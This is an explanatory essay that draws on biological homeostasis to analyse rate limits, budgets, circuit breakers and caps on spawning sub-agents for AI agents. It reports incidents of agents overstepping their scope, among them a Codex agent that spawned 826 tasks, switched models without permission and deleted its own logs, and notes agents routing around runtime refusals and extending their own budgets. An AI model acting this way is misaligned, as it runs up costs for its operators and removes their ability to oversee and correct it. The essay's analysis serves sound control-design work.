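# What homeostatic regulation in organisms suggests about bounding AI agent action rates

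## Feedback, set points and what it means to bound an agent's actions

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within a narrow range while its surroundings change. Organisms also limit their own activity more directly. A nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again for a few thousandths of a second (its refractory period), and an animal that keeps meeting the same harmless stimulus learns to respond to it less (habituation). AI agents seem to pose a related problem. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Nothing guarantees that this loop ends at a sensible point, so an agent can send too many messages, spend too much money, or start other agents that start still more. The usual remedies are limits on how fast an agent can act, how much it can do or spend in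 total, and how many new agents it can start. Some of these resemble the limits in organisms closely enough to raise the question of whether their designers can learn anything from biology.

### Two kinds of feedback

Feedback occurs when the results of a system's past activity alter what it does next. In negative feedback, a deviation causes a response that reduces it, while in positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction.

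Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, divides a negative feedback loop into four parts: the variable under control, a sensor that measures it, a comparator that checks the reading against a desired value (the set point), and effectors that reduce the difference. In a heated room, these are the air temperature, the thermometer, the thermostat and the furnace.

Temperature control is the standard example of feedback in the human body. *Heat-Related Illness in Emergency and Critical Care* describes how receptors in the skin, arteries and brain send readings to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, which triggers sweating when the body is too warm. When the body is too cold, the hypothalamus triggers shivering and narrows the blood vessels of the skin. *Perioperative Hypothermia* reports that the temperature of the head and trunk stays within a few tenths of a degree, apart from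 a daily and monthly swing of about 1 °C, and that activity and shivering can raise heat production to 600% above the resting rate.

In 1965 the physiologist H. T. Hammel put the arrangement into an equation, which Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, reproduce:

R − R₀ = α (T_h − T_set)

Here R is the body's metabolic rate, R₀ its resting value, T_h the measured temperature and T_set the set point. For heat production, α has to be negative, so that a temperature below the set point raises the metabolic rate above its resting value. The extra heat then raises T_h, which reduces both the difference between T_h and T_set and the response. The further the temperature falls below the set point, the more extra heat the body produces, and at the set point it produces no extra heat.

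Physiologists disagree about whether the brain stores T_set. Bechtel and Bich report that Andrej Romanovsky, who studies temperature regulation, denies that the supposed site in the hypothalamus compares temperatures with a reference. He prefers the term "balance point", meaning a balance among many separate loops. Others keep "set point" as a description of behaviour, since the animal acts as if it had one. That looser sense, a value that a regulating system acts to keep, is enough for a comparison with machines. In software, though, the number is actually stored in a settings file, and somebody chose it and can change it.

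The rising phase of a nerve impulse is an example of positive feedback. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 60 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Its membrane contains sodium channels, pores that open when the voltage rises. In *Ionic Mechanisms of Action Potentials*, Byrne describes how a small rise in voltage opens a few channels, letting in positively charged sodium, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Past a threshold (−45 millivolts in Byrne's example), the cycle sustains itself and carries the cell to about +40 millivolts in under a millisecond. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) found that a shift of 4 millivolts could multiply the membrane's sodium conductance, the ease with which sodium crosses it, by about 2.7. At that rate, a shift of 12 millivolts would multiply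 it twentyfold.

The same cell also stops the process. Hodgkin and Huxley used an amplifier to hold the voltage fixed, which breaks the loop because the inflow of sodium can no longer raise the voltage. The sodium conductance still rose and then fell back. The channels had shut by themselves, which is called inactivation. During a normal impulse, slower potassium channels also open and let positive charge out. If a drug blocks these channels, the impulse lasts much longer, but inactivation alone still ends it. The cell therefore has two overlapping ways to stop a self-reinforcing process that it needs to produce an impulse.

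### From the internal environment to homeostasis

The idea that organisms regulate themselves in this way is older than the vocabulary of feedback. The French physiologist Claude Bernard began lecturing in 1854 on the fluids that bathe the body's tissues. *Claude Bernard’s route to the isolation of glycogen* quotes him, in translation, as arguing that "there are really two environments for the animal", an external one that surrounds the organism and an internal one in which its tissues live. In 1878 he called the constancy of the internal environment the condition of a free and independent life. Billman stresses that, for Bernard, stability comes first and makes the independence possible. In Bernard's scheme, plants and cold-blooded animals lack such stability, and their activity rises and falls with the weather.

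The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926 and defined it at length in 1929. He chose the Greek root for "similar" over the one for "same" because he meant conditions that vary a little. He used the example of blood sugar, which he said commonly ranges from 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. If it rises higher, tissues take up the surplus and the liver and muscles store it, and if it falls lower, the body releases sugar from its stores. These corrections start well before any harm, since serious symptoms appear only at about 45 and sugar spills into the kidneys only above 180. Cannon called the gap between 70 and 45 the "margin of safety".

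*How should we teach homeostasis?* points out that the word "homeostasis" has been ambiguous since Cannon used it for both the steady state and the mechanisms that maintain it. In textbooks it has a more specific meaning, the use of negative feedback to keep internal variables within a narrow range, and this is the meaning with an obvious counterpart in engineering. Bechtel and Bich trace that reading to the cyberneticists, the mid-century students of control in animals and machines who took up Norbert Wiener's work, and they think it left out part of Cannon's idea. Cannon wrote more about ranges than about single target values, and he noted that the body often lets a variable wander between limits and uses its more elaborate reactions only when the variable passes them. Later critics of the fixed set point proposed other terms, including allostasis, which is regulation that changes target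 levels in anticipation of need.

In one respect, the limits engineers place on agents are closer to Cannon's picture than to the thermostat. A cap on emails, for example, has no effect until the agent reaches it.

### The agent loop and the runtime

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer and control returns to the user, which Bolin says can take hundreds of calls.

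So the model never acts on the world directly. It outputs a request, and ordinary software called the runtime (Bolin calls it the harness) carries it out. The runtime can refuse or delay any request. The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, describes hooks, which are pieces of the developer's code that run before a tool call and can change or block it. When the runtime denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The refusal therefore becomes another input to the loop, and the agent may respond by looking for a way around it.

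The runtime also controls only some of an agent's actions. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

Is the loop a feedback loop in the physiologist's sense? Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, treat it as one. They write it as

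c_{t+1} = f(c_t, a_t, o_t)

where c is the context (all the text the model has in front of it), a the action it chooses on the basis of that context, and o the observation that comes back. Each result enters the context and shapes the next choice, so the loop is closed. But the equation does not settle whether the feedback is negative or positive. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent runs a test suite, finds three failures, edits the code and runs the suite again until everything passes. That is negative feedback, with failing tests as the deviation. If each edit had broken two more tests, and each new failure had prompted another edit, the same loop would have amplified the trouble. There is also the case that Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness, in which the model repeats its earlier plan and ignores the result. Then the loop is closed on paper only.

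Runaway behaviour, in an agent, is activity that continues or grows because of its own effects, past the point where it serves the task.

### Four things to bound

"Bounding" an agent can mean limiting any of four quantities. The first is its action rate, which is the number of actions with outside effects, such as messages, purchases or tool calls, per unit of time. The second is the total number of such actions. The third is the number of further agents it starts. The average number of new runs that each run starts is called the fan-out number, and if it stays above one, the population of agents tends to grow. The fourth is how much the agent changes some state of the world, such as a bank balance, the contents of a database or the number of people who have received a letter.

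Limiting one of these does not limit the others. Suppose a company has an agent email customers about unpaid invoices, and the runtime allows ten emails an hour. If nobody checks on it for a week, the agent can send 1,680. If the runtime instead caps the total at 100, the agent can send all 100 in the first minute, before anyone notices that the amounts are wrong. If both limits apply to each run separately and the agent starts five helpers, the six of them can send 60 emails an hour and 600 in all. Even if the runtime forbids helpers, a single email to a mailing list with 40,000 subscribers still passes every check.

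A limit on the state of the world, such as a cap of 200 on the customers the company may contact, closes that gap. It doesn't stop an agent from writing to all 200 within seconds, writing to the same 200 every day, or starting a hundred helpers that send nothing but run up a bill.

Real products show the same separation. Anthropic's documentation lists four ways to control the loop: a cap on turns, a cap on spending, a setting for how much the model reasons, and rules on which tools need approval. None of them limits how fast the agent acts. The cap on turns does not strictly limit the number of actions either, because a turn is one pass through the loop and can contain several tool calls. The spending cap includes spending by an agent's helpers, so it addresses the financial side of the problem of the five helpers.

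OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes settings that limit how many agents may be open at once (six by default) and how deep the nesting may go (one level by default, so an agent's helpers cannot start helpers). It warns that the cap on open agents does not remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper nesting. A cap of six at once also still allows many agents to run one after another. According to the page, Codex starts helpers only when the user explicitly asks, but later OpenAI documentation also allows project instructions to call for delegation and describes a top setting, Ultra, at which the model delegates on its own initiative.

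Biological limits also differ in whether they bound a rate or a state. A refractory period limits how often a neuron can fire, while homeostasis keeps a variable such as body temperature within a range. The hypothalamus ends shivering when body temperature recovers, not after a set number of shivers.

### The argument from organisms to agents

The case for borrowing from biology can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

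1. Organisms contain processes that would run away if nothing checked them.
2. Organisms have limits on these processes, and the limits work.
3. AI agents run away in similar ways.
4. So similar limits should work for AI agents.

The nerve impulse is a fair example of what the first two premises describe, because it is an explosive process that the cell reliably shuts down. The third premise is about software, so it needs evidence from software.

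Similar arguments have been made for some time. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) observes that humans are autonomous intelligent agents who have avoided the problems that poorly specified goals and control mechanisms could cause in machines, and proposes that understanding human self-regulation could guide the design of safe AI agents. Wang and colleagues use homeostasis as a model for keeping a long-running agent on its task. They propose a fast inner loop that holds the current goal steady, for instance by periodically putting the original instructions back into the context, and a slow outer loop that revises the goal when the inner loop keeps failing. Their proposal addresses goal drift, but an agent can stay exactly on task and still send 600 emails, so applying homeostasis to action rates needs a separate argument.

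The "should" in the conclusion can be weak or strong. On the weak reading, engineers should look to organisms for ideas, which they would then have to test like any others. On the strong reading, a limit's record in organisms is itself a reason to expect a similar limit to hold in agents.

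## How AI agents come to act too much

The third premise of that argument, that runaway activity in AI agents resembles runaway activity in organisms, needs cases from real software. An agent can act too much in at least four ways. It can retry a step that keeps failing, repeat a step that has already succeeded, start agents that start more agents, or continue after the task is done. A single incident can involve more than one of these.

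### Retrying a step that failed

When a tool call fails, the runtime adds the error message to the context and queries the model again. Retrying is often sensible, because the server may have been busy or the command may have contained a typo. But if the agent cannot change the cause, each attempt produces the same error, which prompts another attempt, and the basic loop has no counter to stop the retries.

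This is closer to negative feedback with a correction that doesn't work than to the positive feedback in the rising phase of the nerve impulse. In Hammel's equation, the extra heat stops only when the temperature is back at the set point. Similarly, a furnace in a house with the windows open runs all night because the house never reaches the set temperature.

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, documents an expensive example that involved no attacker. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a global financial-services provider had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it direct access to read and change internal billing databases. The agent came to a corrupted null value (a null normally marks a field as empty) and called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the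 tool failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping or passing the record to a person. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

Those figures work out to at least four calls a second, at about $3.30 a call. The calls would have cost money whatever the agent's permissions were, but the agent could disrupt transactions only because it could write to the databases. Churchill argues that the job required it to read the ledger and, at most, propose changes. With that narrower access, the same loop would still have wasted the money but would not have changed the company's records.

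Showing how retrying relates to failure in general takes more than one incident. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) provides figures from 260 runs, in which 13 models each attempted the same 20 tasks. Each task came from a published biology study. The agent received raw data, a research objective and guidance on methods, and had to reproduce some of the study's results as data files. The 20 tasks required 138 files in total. A program compared each file with the published version, and a run's score was the share of its files that came close enough. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, averaged 0.48. Another language model then reviewed a condensed record of each run and tagged any of ten kinds of failure it found.

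Repetitive retry loops were about 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring group of runs as in runs overall. None occurred in the 65 runs in the highest-scoring group.

The figures show that loops and low scores go together, but not that loops cause low scores. A hard task could produce both. Agents averaged 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, against 0.36 on the others, and a dataset that strains the machine could cause both repeated retries and a poor result. A weaker model might also loop more and score worse for separate reasons. The model that assigned the tags also had access to the grades, and a bad grade may have made it more likely to label a series of attempts a loop. Testing whether loops cause failure would require interrupting them in some runs, leaving them alone in others, and comparing the scores.

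The ledger agent was unusual compared with the agents in the benchmark. The average benchmark run took 695 turns over 6.8 hours and cost $43, or about 100 turns an hour at six cents each. The ledger agent made calls roughly 150 times as fast, at more than fifty times the price. The comparison is rough because one turn can contain several calls, but at four calls a second the agent probably had many calls running at once and did not wait for each result before making the next.

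### Repeating a step that succeeded

An agent may repeat a step it has already finished if the model ignores the result, as in the feedback blindness that Wang and colleagues describe. It may also repeat the step if the result arrives late or is lost when the runtime shortens a long context. The BixBench3 runtime shortened the context automatically whenever it was 90% full.

Whether repeating a step does any harm depends on the step. If an agent sets a customer's credit limit to $500 twice, the limit is still $500, but if it pays a supplier's $500 bill twice, the company loses $500.

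The agent in the DN42 incident of May 2026 repeated a step of the second kind. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's main routes. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's introductory message. In it, the agent described itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join and index the network. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, would expire.

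InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that this key gave the agent full access to the operator's account. The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, plus load balancers and other services, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits a second with capacity to spare. It then repeatedly reapplied its template, the file AWS uses to build the set-up, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. The DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

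Spread over a day, the original bill comes to about $270 an hour, a small fraction of what the ledger agent spent in its hour. But the DN42 agent did not need to act quickly or often to spend it, because rented servers cost money for as long as they run, even if the agent that started them does nothing more. The first five servers were already far more than the job needed, so repetition was not the only mistake. InfoQ does not divide the bill between the original set-up and the copies.

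### Starting agents that start others

An agent that can start helpers may hand them parts of its task, and if the helpers can do the same, the number of runs depends on the fan-out number (new runs per run). If we write it as m, the expected total, counting the first run, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + …

When m is one half, the average total never exceeds two, however long the process continues, but when m is two, it reaches 2,047 after ten generations of helpers.

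This is positive feedback in the strict sense, since more runs lead to more runs. It also resembles the nerve impulse more than the other patterns do, which also dies away below a threshold and sustains itself above it. But sodium channels shut by themselves soon after they open, which helps end the impulse, and nothing comparable makes later generations of agents less likely to start helpers. So the third premise fits this pattern best, but even here it covers only how the process grows.

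Real examples are harder to find. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that in July 2026 a user asked Codex to check the interface of one part of a product. From that one prompt, the agent created 826 child tasks, which cost an estimated $78,000, or about $94 each. It also switched to a more capable model without asking.

The evidence for this incident is thin. The cost is an estimate, and according to Cross the agent deleted most of its own logs, making it practically impossible to reconstruct its decisions. It is therefore unclear whether the first run started all 826 tasks itself or whether some of them started others. This matters for prevention because a limit on nesting would stop a chain of helpers starting helpers, but not one agent starting 826 helpers directly.

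### Carrying on after the task is done

Because the model's final answer ends the loop, the model that does the work also decides when the work is finished. In BixBench3, for example, a run continued until the agent called a tool named "submit" or the run reached 24 hours or 5,000 messages.

This goes wrong most easily when the task has no clear end, or when the model keeps widening it. The Codex incident is the nearest case. The user had asked for a check of the interface, and the agent went on to the product's internal systems, its sign-in process, audits and release work. Cross's explanation is that it treated the prompt as permission to do whatever it judged necessary. Each of those jobs might be useful to somebody, which is part of the difficulty, because a model can nearly always find another improvement to make. (An instruction to maximise something, such as sales, has no finishing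 point at all.)

An agent can also fail to stop within a single turn. Many models reason in text before they act, up to a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, found that the model Qwen3.6-27B often overran this limit and returned an empty turn, a failure they call "thinking-runaway". An agent in this state uses time and money without acting, so a limit on actions would not affect it.

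Luo and colleagues tested a method in which a second model diagnoses an agent's failures and rewrites the software around it, leaving the agent's own model unchanged. The method produced a repair that switched reasoning off only after a turn had overrun. On LiveCode, a set of programming problems, the revised software raised the share solved in one attempt from 58.1% to 71.8%, measured on problems not used to develop it. Giving the model sixteen times as many tokens did not reproduce the gain, which suggests that it was not merely running out of tokens. Switching reasoning off throughout also failed to reproduce it, which suggests that the model still needed to reason on many of the problems. A rival method that could change only the prompt found no improvement in 47 rounds on LiveCode.

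Because Luo and colleagues changed the software and measured the result, this is better evidence about causes than the correlation in BixBench3. But the repair suits only some models. On competition mathematics, it also helped a larger Qwen model that overran in the same way, but it never took effect with Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned too little. A change that made Gemini reason more raised its score by 15.3 percentage points, but adding that change to the larger Qwen model's improved software lowered that model's score by 15.7 points.

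Agents can also stop too early. In BixBench3, premature termination was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group as in all runs, nearly the same ratio as for retry loops. A limit that makes agents stop sooner could therefore reduce retry loops but increase premature termination.

### Why the patterns need different limits

The ledger, DN42 and Codex incidents arose from the agents' ordinary operation, not from an attack. The harm built up over many calls or servers, none of them ruinous alone, and nothing in the software kept a running total that could stop the agent. The DN42 operator learned of the problem from a card charge, partly because AWS billing data can lag by up to a day.

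But the two agents showed different warning signs. The ledger agent's trouble began with an error that it repeatedly failed to correct, so a rule that halted it after, say, five failures in a row would probably have ended the incident almost at once. The same rule would have missed the DN42 agent, because the step that agent repeated kept succeeding. Its runtime needed to check whether the servers already existed.

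Slowing the agents down would also have affected them unequally. At one call a second, the ledger agent could have made at most 3,600 calls in its hour. Those calls would still have cost about $12,000, but that is $38,000 less than the actual cost. The DN42 agent could have waited ten minutes between actions and still left the servers running all day.

When an agent starts helpers, the runtime has to count actions across all of them. An agent that carries on past the end of its task may produce no errors, duplicates or helpers, and each step may look like ordinary work. To detect this overrun, the runtime needs a definition of "finished" written before the agent starts. Without one, it can only cap the total number of actions, which will sometimes cut off useful work.

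## Rate limits, cooldowns, budgets and caps on starting new agents

Most limits that engineers put on AI agents come from older work on networks and cloud computing. For each one, the runtime counts something, such as calls, failures, dollars or new agents, and refuses or delays the next request once the count is too high. What a limit can stop depends mainly on what the runtime counts and how up to date the count is.

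### Token buckets and cooldowns

A rate limit has to deal with bursts. An agent may have good reason to read 20 files in a few seconds and then do nothing for a minute, so a strict rule of one action every ten seconds would slow it down for no benefit. A cap of 360 actions per clock hour allows such bursts, but it also lets an agent use one hour's allowance just before the hour ends and the next hour's just after, for a total of 720 actions within a minute or two.

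The usual compromise is the token bucket. The runtime keeps a store of permits, called tokens (unrelated to the tokens that language models process), and each action uses one. New permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When it is empty, the runtime refuses new actions or holds them until the next permit arrives. In *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, a data packet of size S needs S permits. A runtime could likewise require one permit to read a file and ten to make a payment.

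If the bucket holds at most b permits and r new ones arrive per second, an agent begins any period of T seconds with at most b permits and receives at most rT more. So the number of actions it can take in that time is at most

b + rT

Suppose the runtime had given the ledger agent, which made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, a bucket of 20 permits with one new permit every 10 seconds. At four calls a second, the agent would have emptied the bucket in about five seconds, and then could have made only six calls a minute. In an hour, it could have made at most 20 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 380 calls, costing about $1,270 at the incident's average cost per call.

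That is about 97% less than the actual bill, but the bound keeps growing with T. In a day, the same bucket would allow 8,660 calls, costing nearly $29,000. A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, which helps little if nobody is watching.

A cooldown is a compulsory wait after each action, equivalent to a bucket that holds a single permit. With a wait of c seconds, an agent can take at most 1 + T/c actions in T seconds. A ten-second cooldown would have allowed the ledger agent 361 calls in the hour, slightly fewer than the bucket. In the first five seconds, however, the bucket allows 20 actions and the cooldown allows one. The cooldown is probably the better choice for emails to customers, because each wrong email does its own damage. It is a nuisance for reading files, since 20 reads would take more than three minutes.

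AI companies already limit how fast customers can query their models, but those limits are far too high to restrain a single agent. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket applied to each customer organisation, partly to manage capacity and prevent abuse. The lowest standard allowance for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute. The ledger agent made about 250 calls a minute to other software, which a limit on model requests would not have counted. Even an agent that queried the model at that pace would use only a sixteenth of the allowance.

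Anthropic also limits how much text a customer can send per minute. By default, cached text, which the service has recently processed and stored, does not count toward this limit. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute can send ten million if 80% of them come from the cache. An agent stuck in a loop sends nearly the same context every time, so if its developer has turned caching on, most of what it sends may not count toward the limit.

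### Limits that respond to failure

A token bucket counts a failed call the same as a successful one. For retries, engineers use waits that grow after each failure.

The runtime might wait one second before the first retry, two before the second, four before the third, and so on. After n retries, the waits add up to 2ⁿ − 1 seconds. Only 11 retries fit in an hour, because a twelfth would bring the total wait to 4,095 seconds. If all of the ledger agent's calls had been attempts at the same failed step, this rule would have limited it to 12 calls, costing about $40.

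Engineers usually cap the wait between retries, because otherwise a service that recovers after a long outage could sit unused for hours until the next retry. With a one-minute cap, the ledger agent could have made 65 calls. Engineers also add a small random amount to each wait, so that a thousand programs that failed together don't all retry at the same instant.

This is harder with language models because the runtime may not recognise their retries. An ordinary program retries by repeating the same request, but a model may change an argument, reword a query or try a different tool. The runtime may then treat the call as a new action and reset the delay to one second. Counting failures per tool rather than per identical request makes the rule harder to get around, but also delays some calls that would have worked.

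The runtime must also check whether waiting can help. When a customer exceeds a rate limit, Anthropic's service returns a 429 error, often with the number of seconds to wait. A customer that has reached its monthly spending cap also gets a 429, but with no waiting time, because every retry will fail until the next month begins or the customer obtains a higher limit. Software that retries after every 429 could continue for weeks. To prevent this, Anthropic includes a second code in the error message to distinguish the spending cap from the rate limit.

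The circuit breaker is named after the switch that cuts off an overloaded electrical circuit. While the breaker is closed, calls go through. After a set number of failures in a row, say five, it opens and the runtime blocks further calls of that kind. After a pause of perhaps ten minutes, the runtime lets one trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and stays open for another ten minutes if it fails. Under this rule, and again assuming that every call was a failed attempt at the same step, the ledger agent would have made ten calls in the hour for about $33.

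The advantage over halting the agent is that work resumes by itself once the fault clears, which suits a server that is briefly down. But a corrupted record does not repair itself, so the ledger agent would have made its trial call every ten minutes until a person looked at the record.

Both rules depend on what counts as a failure. If an agent successfully re-reads a record before each failed attempt to format it, it never reaches five failures in a row unless the runtime counts each tool separately. A call that returns a wrong answer without an error message also counts as a success. And if several agents share a breaker, one agent that keeps sending malformed requests can shut the others out of a working tool.

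### Caps on steps, time and spending

An action budget is a fixed total, so unlike a rate limit, it does not allow more activity the longer an agent runs. The runtime adds up steps, minutes or dollars and stops the agent when the total reaches the cap. A cap of 100 calls would have held the ledger agent to about $330, whether it ran for an hour or a month.

It is difficult to decide how high a cap should be. The average run in the BixBench3 benchmark took 695 turns, so a cap that seems generous for sorting customer complaints could stop a scientific analysis long before it was done. Time limits also have to account for the fact that an agent often sits idle while it waits for its user. Docker, whose software can run agents under such caps, points out that if the clock ran during a ten-minute absence, the user's next message would immediately trip a two-minute limit.

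In Docker's design, an agent that crosses any limit stops with a message naming the limit and the amounts involved, and the runtime records "budget exceeded" as the reason. Monitoring software can then tell a run that hit a limit from one that finished. Without such a record, someone might mistake a half-finished account reconciliation for a complete one.

Ramp Labs, the research group of the finance software company Ramp, tested whether coding agents could decide for themselves if they needed a bigger budget. When an agent reached its token limit, it had to choose between extending its budget and stopping. Agents extended 97% of the time when the prompt presented extension as the default, and 79% when it presented the options neutrally. Ramp Labs found that the agents' reasons followed the wording of the prompt more than the state of the code. Some of those extensions may have been justified,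 since unfinished work is a good reason to continue. But wording alone changed the rate by 18 points, which is a strong reason to leave the decision to the runtime or a person.

A budget also has to cover the right stretch of work. The dollar budget in Anthropic's Agent SDK counts only spending in the current call to the SDK, which can include many passes through the loop. According to Anthropic, earlier spending in a resumed session doesn't count, and clearing the conversation starts the budget over. A program that automatically resumes a stalled agent may therefore give it a new budget each time. If the program resumes the agent every hour with a $10 budget, the agent can spend $240 a day without exceeding its limit.

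### Alerts and hard limits

Some settings that look like caps only send a notification. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which notifies the customer while traffic continues, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. Entering a monthly figure sets a hard limit only if the customer also turns on enforcement.

Customers have confused limits that block traffic with limits that only send notifications. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that project limits had stopped blocking traffic and now only sent notifications. According to the customer, OpenAI's support staff confirmed this and agreed that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI's current documentation again describes enforceable limits for projects and whole organisations, but the episode is a reason to test a limit before relying on it, for example by setting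 it very low and checking that requests fail.

A good reason to choose the weaker option is that a hard limit can interrupt a customer's live services, as OpenAI warns. A shop that runs its customer chat and an experimental agent on the same account could lose the chat if the agent uses up the limit overnight.

Anthropic enforces monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 on its three standard tiers, but not on custom contracts. When an organisation reaches its cap, its access pauses until the next month unless it gets a higher limit. The top cap is four times the ledger agent's entire bill, so a large customer would need to set its own lower limit to stop a loss of that size. Customers can set limits for the whole organisation or for separate workspaces, and a low limit on the experimental agent's workspace would solve the shop's problem. But Anthropic doesn't allow a spending limit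 on the default workspace, so the shop would first have to move the agent out of it.

### Why spending overshoots its limit

Even a hard limit acts only on the spending that the system has measured. If an agent keeps spending while the measurements catch up, then roughly

overshoot = spending rate × measurement delay

The ledger agent spent almost $14 a second, so a one-second delay would add $14 to the bill and a one-minute delay about $830. The DN42 agent spent only about $270 an hour, but because AWS billing lags by a day, it could have exceeded a $100 budget by another $6,500, nearly the whole bill, before the budget took effect.

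InfoQ reports another case in which the delay mattered. Attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys and used them to query Claude models through AWS. The agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 for a single day. The charge came from theft rather than a runaway agent, but either could spend the money well before AWS's budget controls detected it.

A budget cap can stop a runaway if it takes effect within seconds and is set low enough. OpenAI says its hard limits allow only a small amount of extra usage before all its systems register that a customer has reached the limit. Microsoft argues that a monthly budget cap cannot stop a runaway because it "acts on a total that is only known after the fact," which is true of a cap that depends on day-old billing data but not of every cap.

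Counting actions instead of money can shorten the delay. InfoQ points out that AWS's activity log records the start of a server within minutes. If an alert on new servers had reached the DN42 operator within five minutes, and the operator had shut everything down at once, the bill would have been a little over $20 at the average rate. A permission rule that forbids large servers works even better, because it blocks the action before any money is spent.

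Even if spending were measured instantly, an agent could still exceed its cap by the cost of the action in progress. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes tests at the software company Orbyt Labs in which a one-cent cap stopped runs only after they had cost about 48 and 40 cents, figures estimated from subscription usage rather than taken from invoices. A blogger who writes as LinuxJedi got a similar result when testing a one-cent cap on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees, the agent stopped after a single turn, at a cost of about eight cents.

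Spending reached 48 times the limit, but the excess of 47 cents would be less than 5% of a $10 ceiling. A cap therefore has to be large compared with a single step. GitHub gives similar advice for its coding agent, Copilot. It recommends session limits of more than 30 credits because most calls to the model use more than 20, and it calls these limits soft because a response in progress always finishes.

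Parallel requests make the excess larger. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that offers spending limits for AI services, checks the limit before each request but records the cost afterwards, so many simultaneous requests can pass the check before any of their costs are recorded. If 100 requests at $3.33 each are under way when the total reaches the limit, the bill can exceed the limit by about $330.

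The remedy is to reserve money before each call. The runtime sets aside the most the call could cost, refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it, and returns the difference afterwards. Bartak admits that Orbyt's test protocol wrongly used "reservation" for a rule that stops only after the limit has been crossed, and proposes checks that a real reservation would have to pass. Anthropic handles rate limits in a similar way, estimating a request's input at the start and correcting the figure as the request proceeds. The drawback of reservation is that money set aside for a call is unavailable to other calls until that call finishes, even if it turns out to be cheap. An agent whose reservations bring it near its limit may have to wait even though it has spent very little.

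### Caps on starting new agents

None of these limits holds if an agent can start other agents that each get their own allowance. How far total activity can exceed the limits depends on the fan-out number, m, which is how many new agents each agent starts.

If m stays the same, each generation is on average m times as large as the last, which gives the series 1 + m + m² + m³ + … for the expected total S. Multiplying every term by m gives the same series without its first term, so S − mS = 1, and therefore

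S = 1/(1 − m)

This holds only when m is below one, because otherwise the terms do not shrink. At m = 0.9, the expected total is 10 runs, and at m = 0.99 it is 100. When m is close to one, a small change in the agents' behavior can therefore have a large effect on the total.

If each run starts more than one new agent, the total number of runs grows without limit. If every run starts three, the total after five generations is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 runs. At $94 each, the estimated average for the child tasks in the Codex incident, those runs would cost about $34,000.

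When m is exactly one, each generation adds one run to the expected total. If each run starts exactly one other, the chain never ends. If half the runs start two others and half start none, every chain eventually dies out, but a few last so long that the expected total is still infinite.

Chance can also hide the danger in testing. Imagine that each run is equally likely to start three others or none, so that m is 1.5. The probability q that the whole chain dies out by itself satisfies

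q = ½ + ½q³

because either the first run starts nothing, or it starts three chains that all die out. The solution below one is about 0.62. A developer who tried this system twice would have a 38% chance of seeing it end harmlessly both times.

Delays slow the growth in the number of runs but do not stop it. Suppose each run works for ten minutes before it starts three more. The system reaches 364 runs after 50 minutes. If the runtime makes every run wait another ten minutes before starting helpers, the system reaches 364 runs after 100 minutes. The delay lengthens each generation but leaves m at three, so the operator only gains 50 minutes in which to intervene.

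A single token bucket shared by all the agents works better. If the system gets one permit every ten seconds to start an agent, it can start about 360 an hour, however large m is. Growth becomes steady instead of explosive, and excess requests wait in a queue. To end growth altogether, the runtime has to bring m below one or set one cap on the combined total for the first run and all its descendants.

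### GitHub's combination of limits

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines these limits, as GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes. The system runs AI agents automatically when something happens in a code repository, such as a user opening an issue (a bug report or request). The agents can only read, so to write a comment, assign another agent or start another workflow, they must submit a request to separate software that validates it and applies limits.

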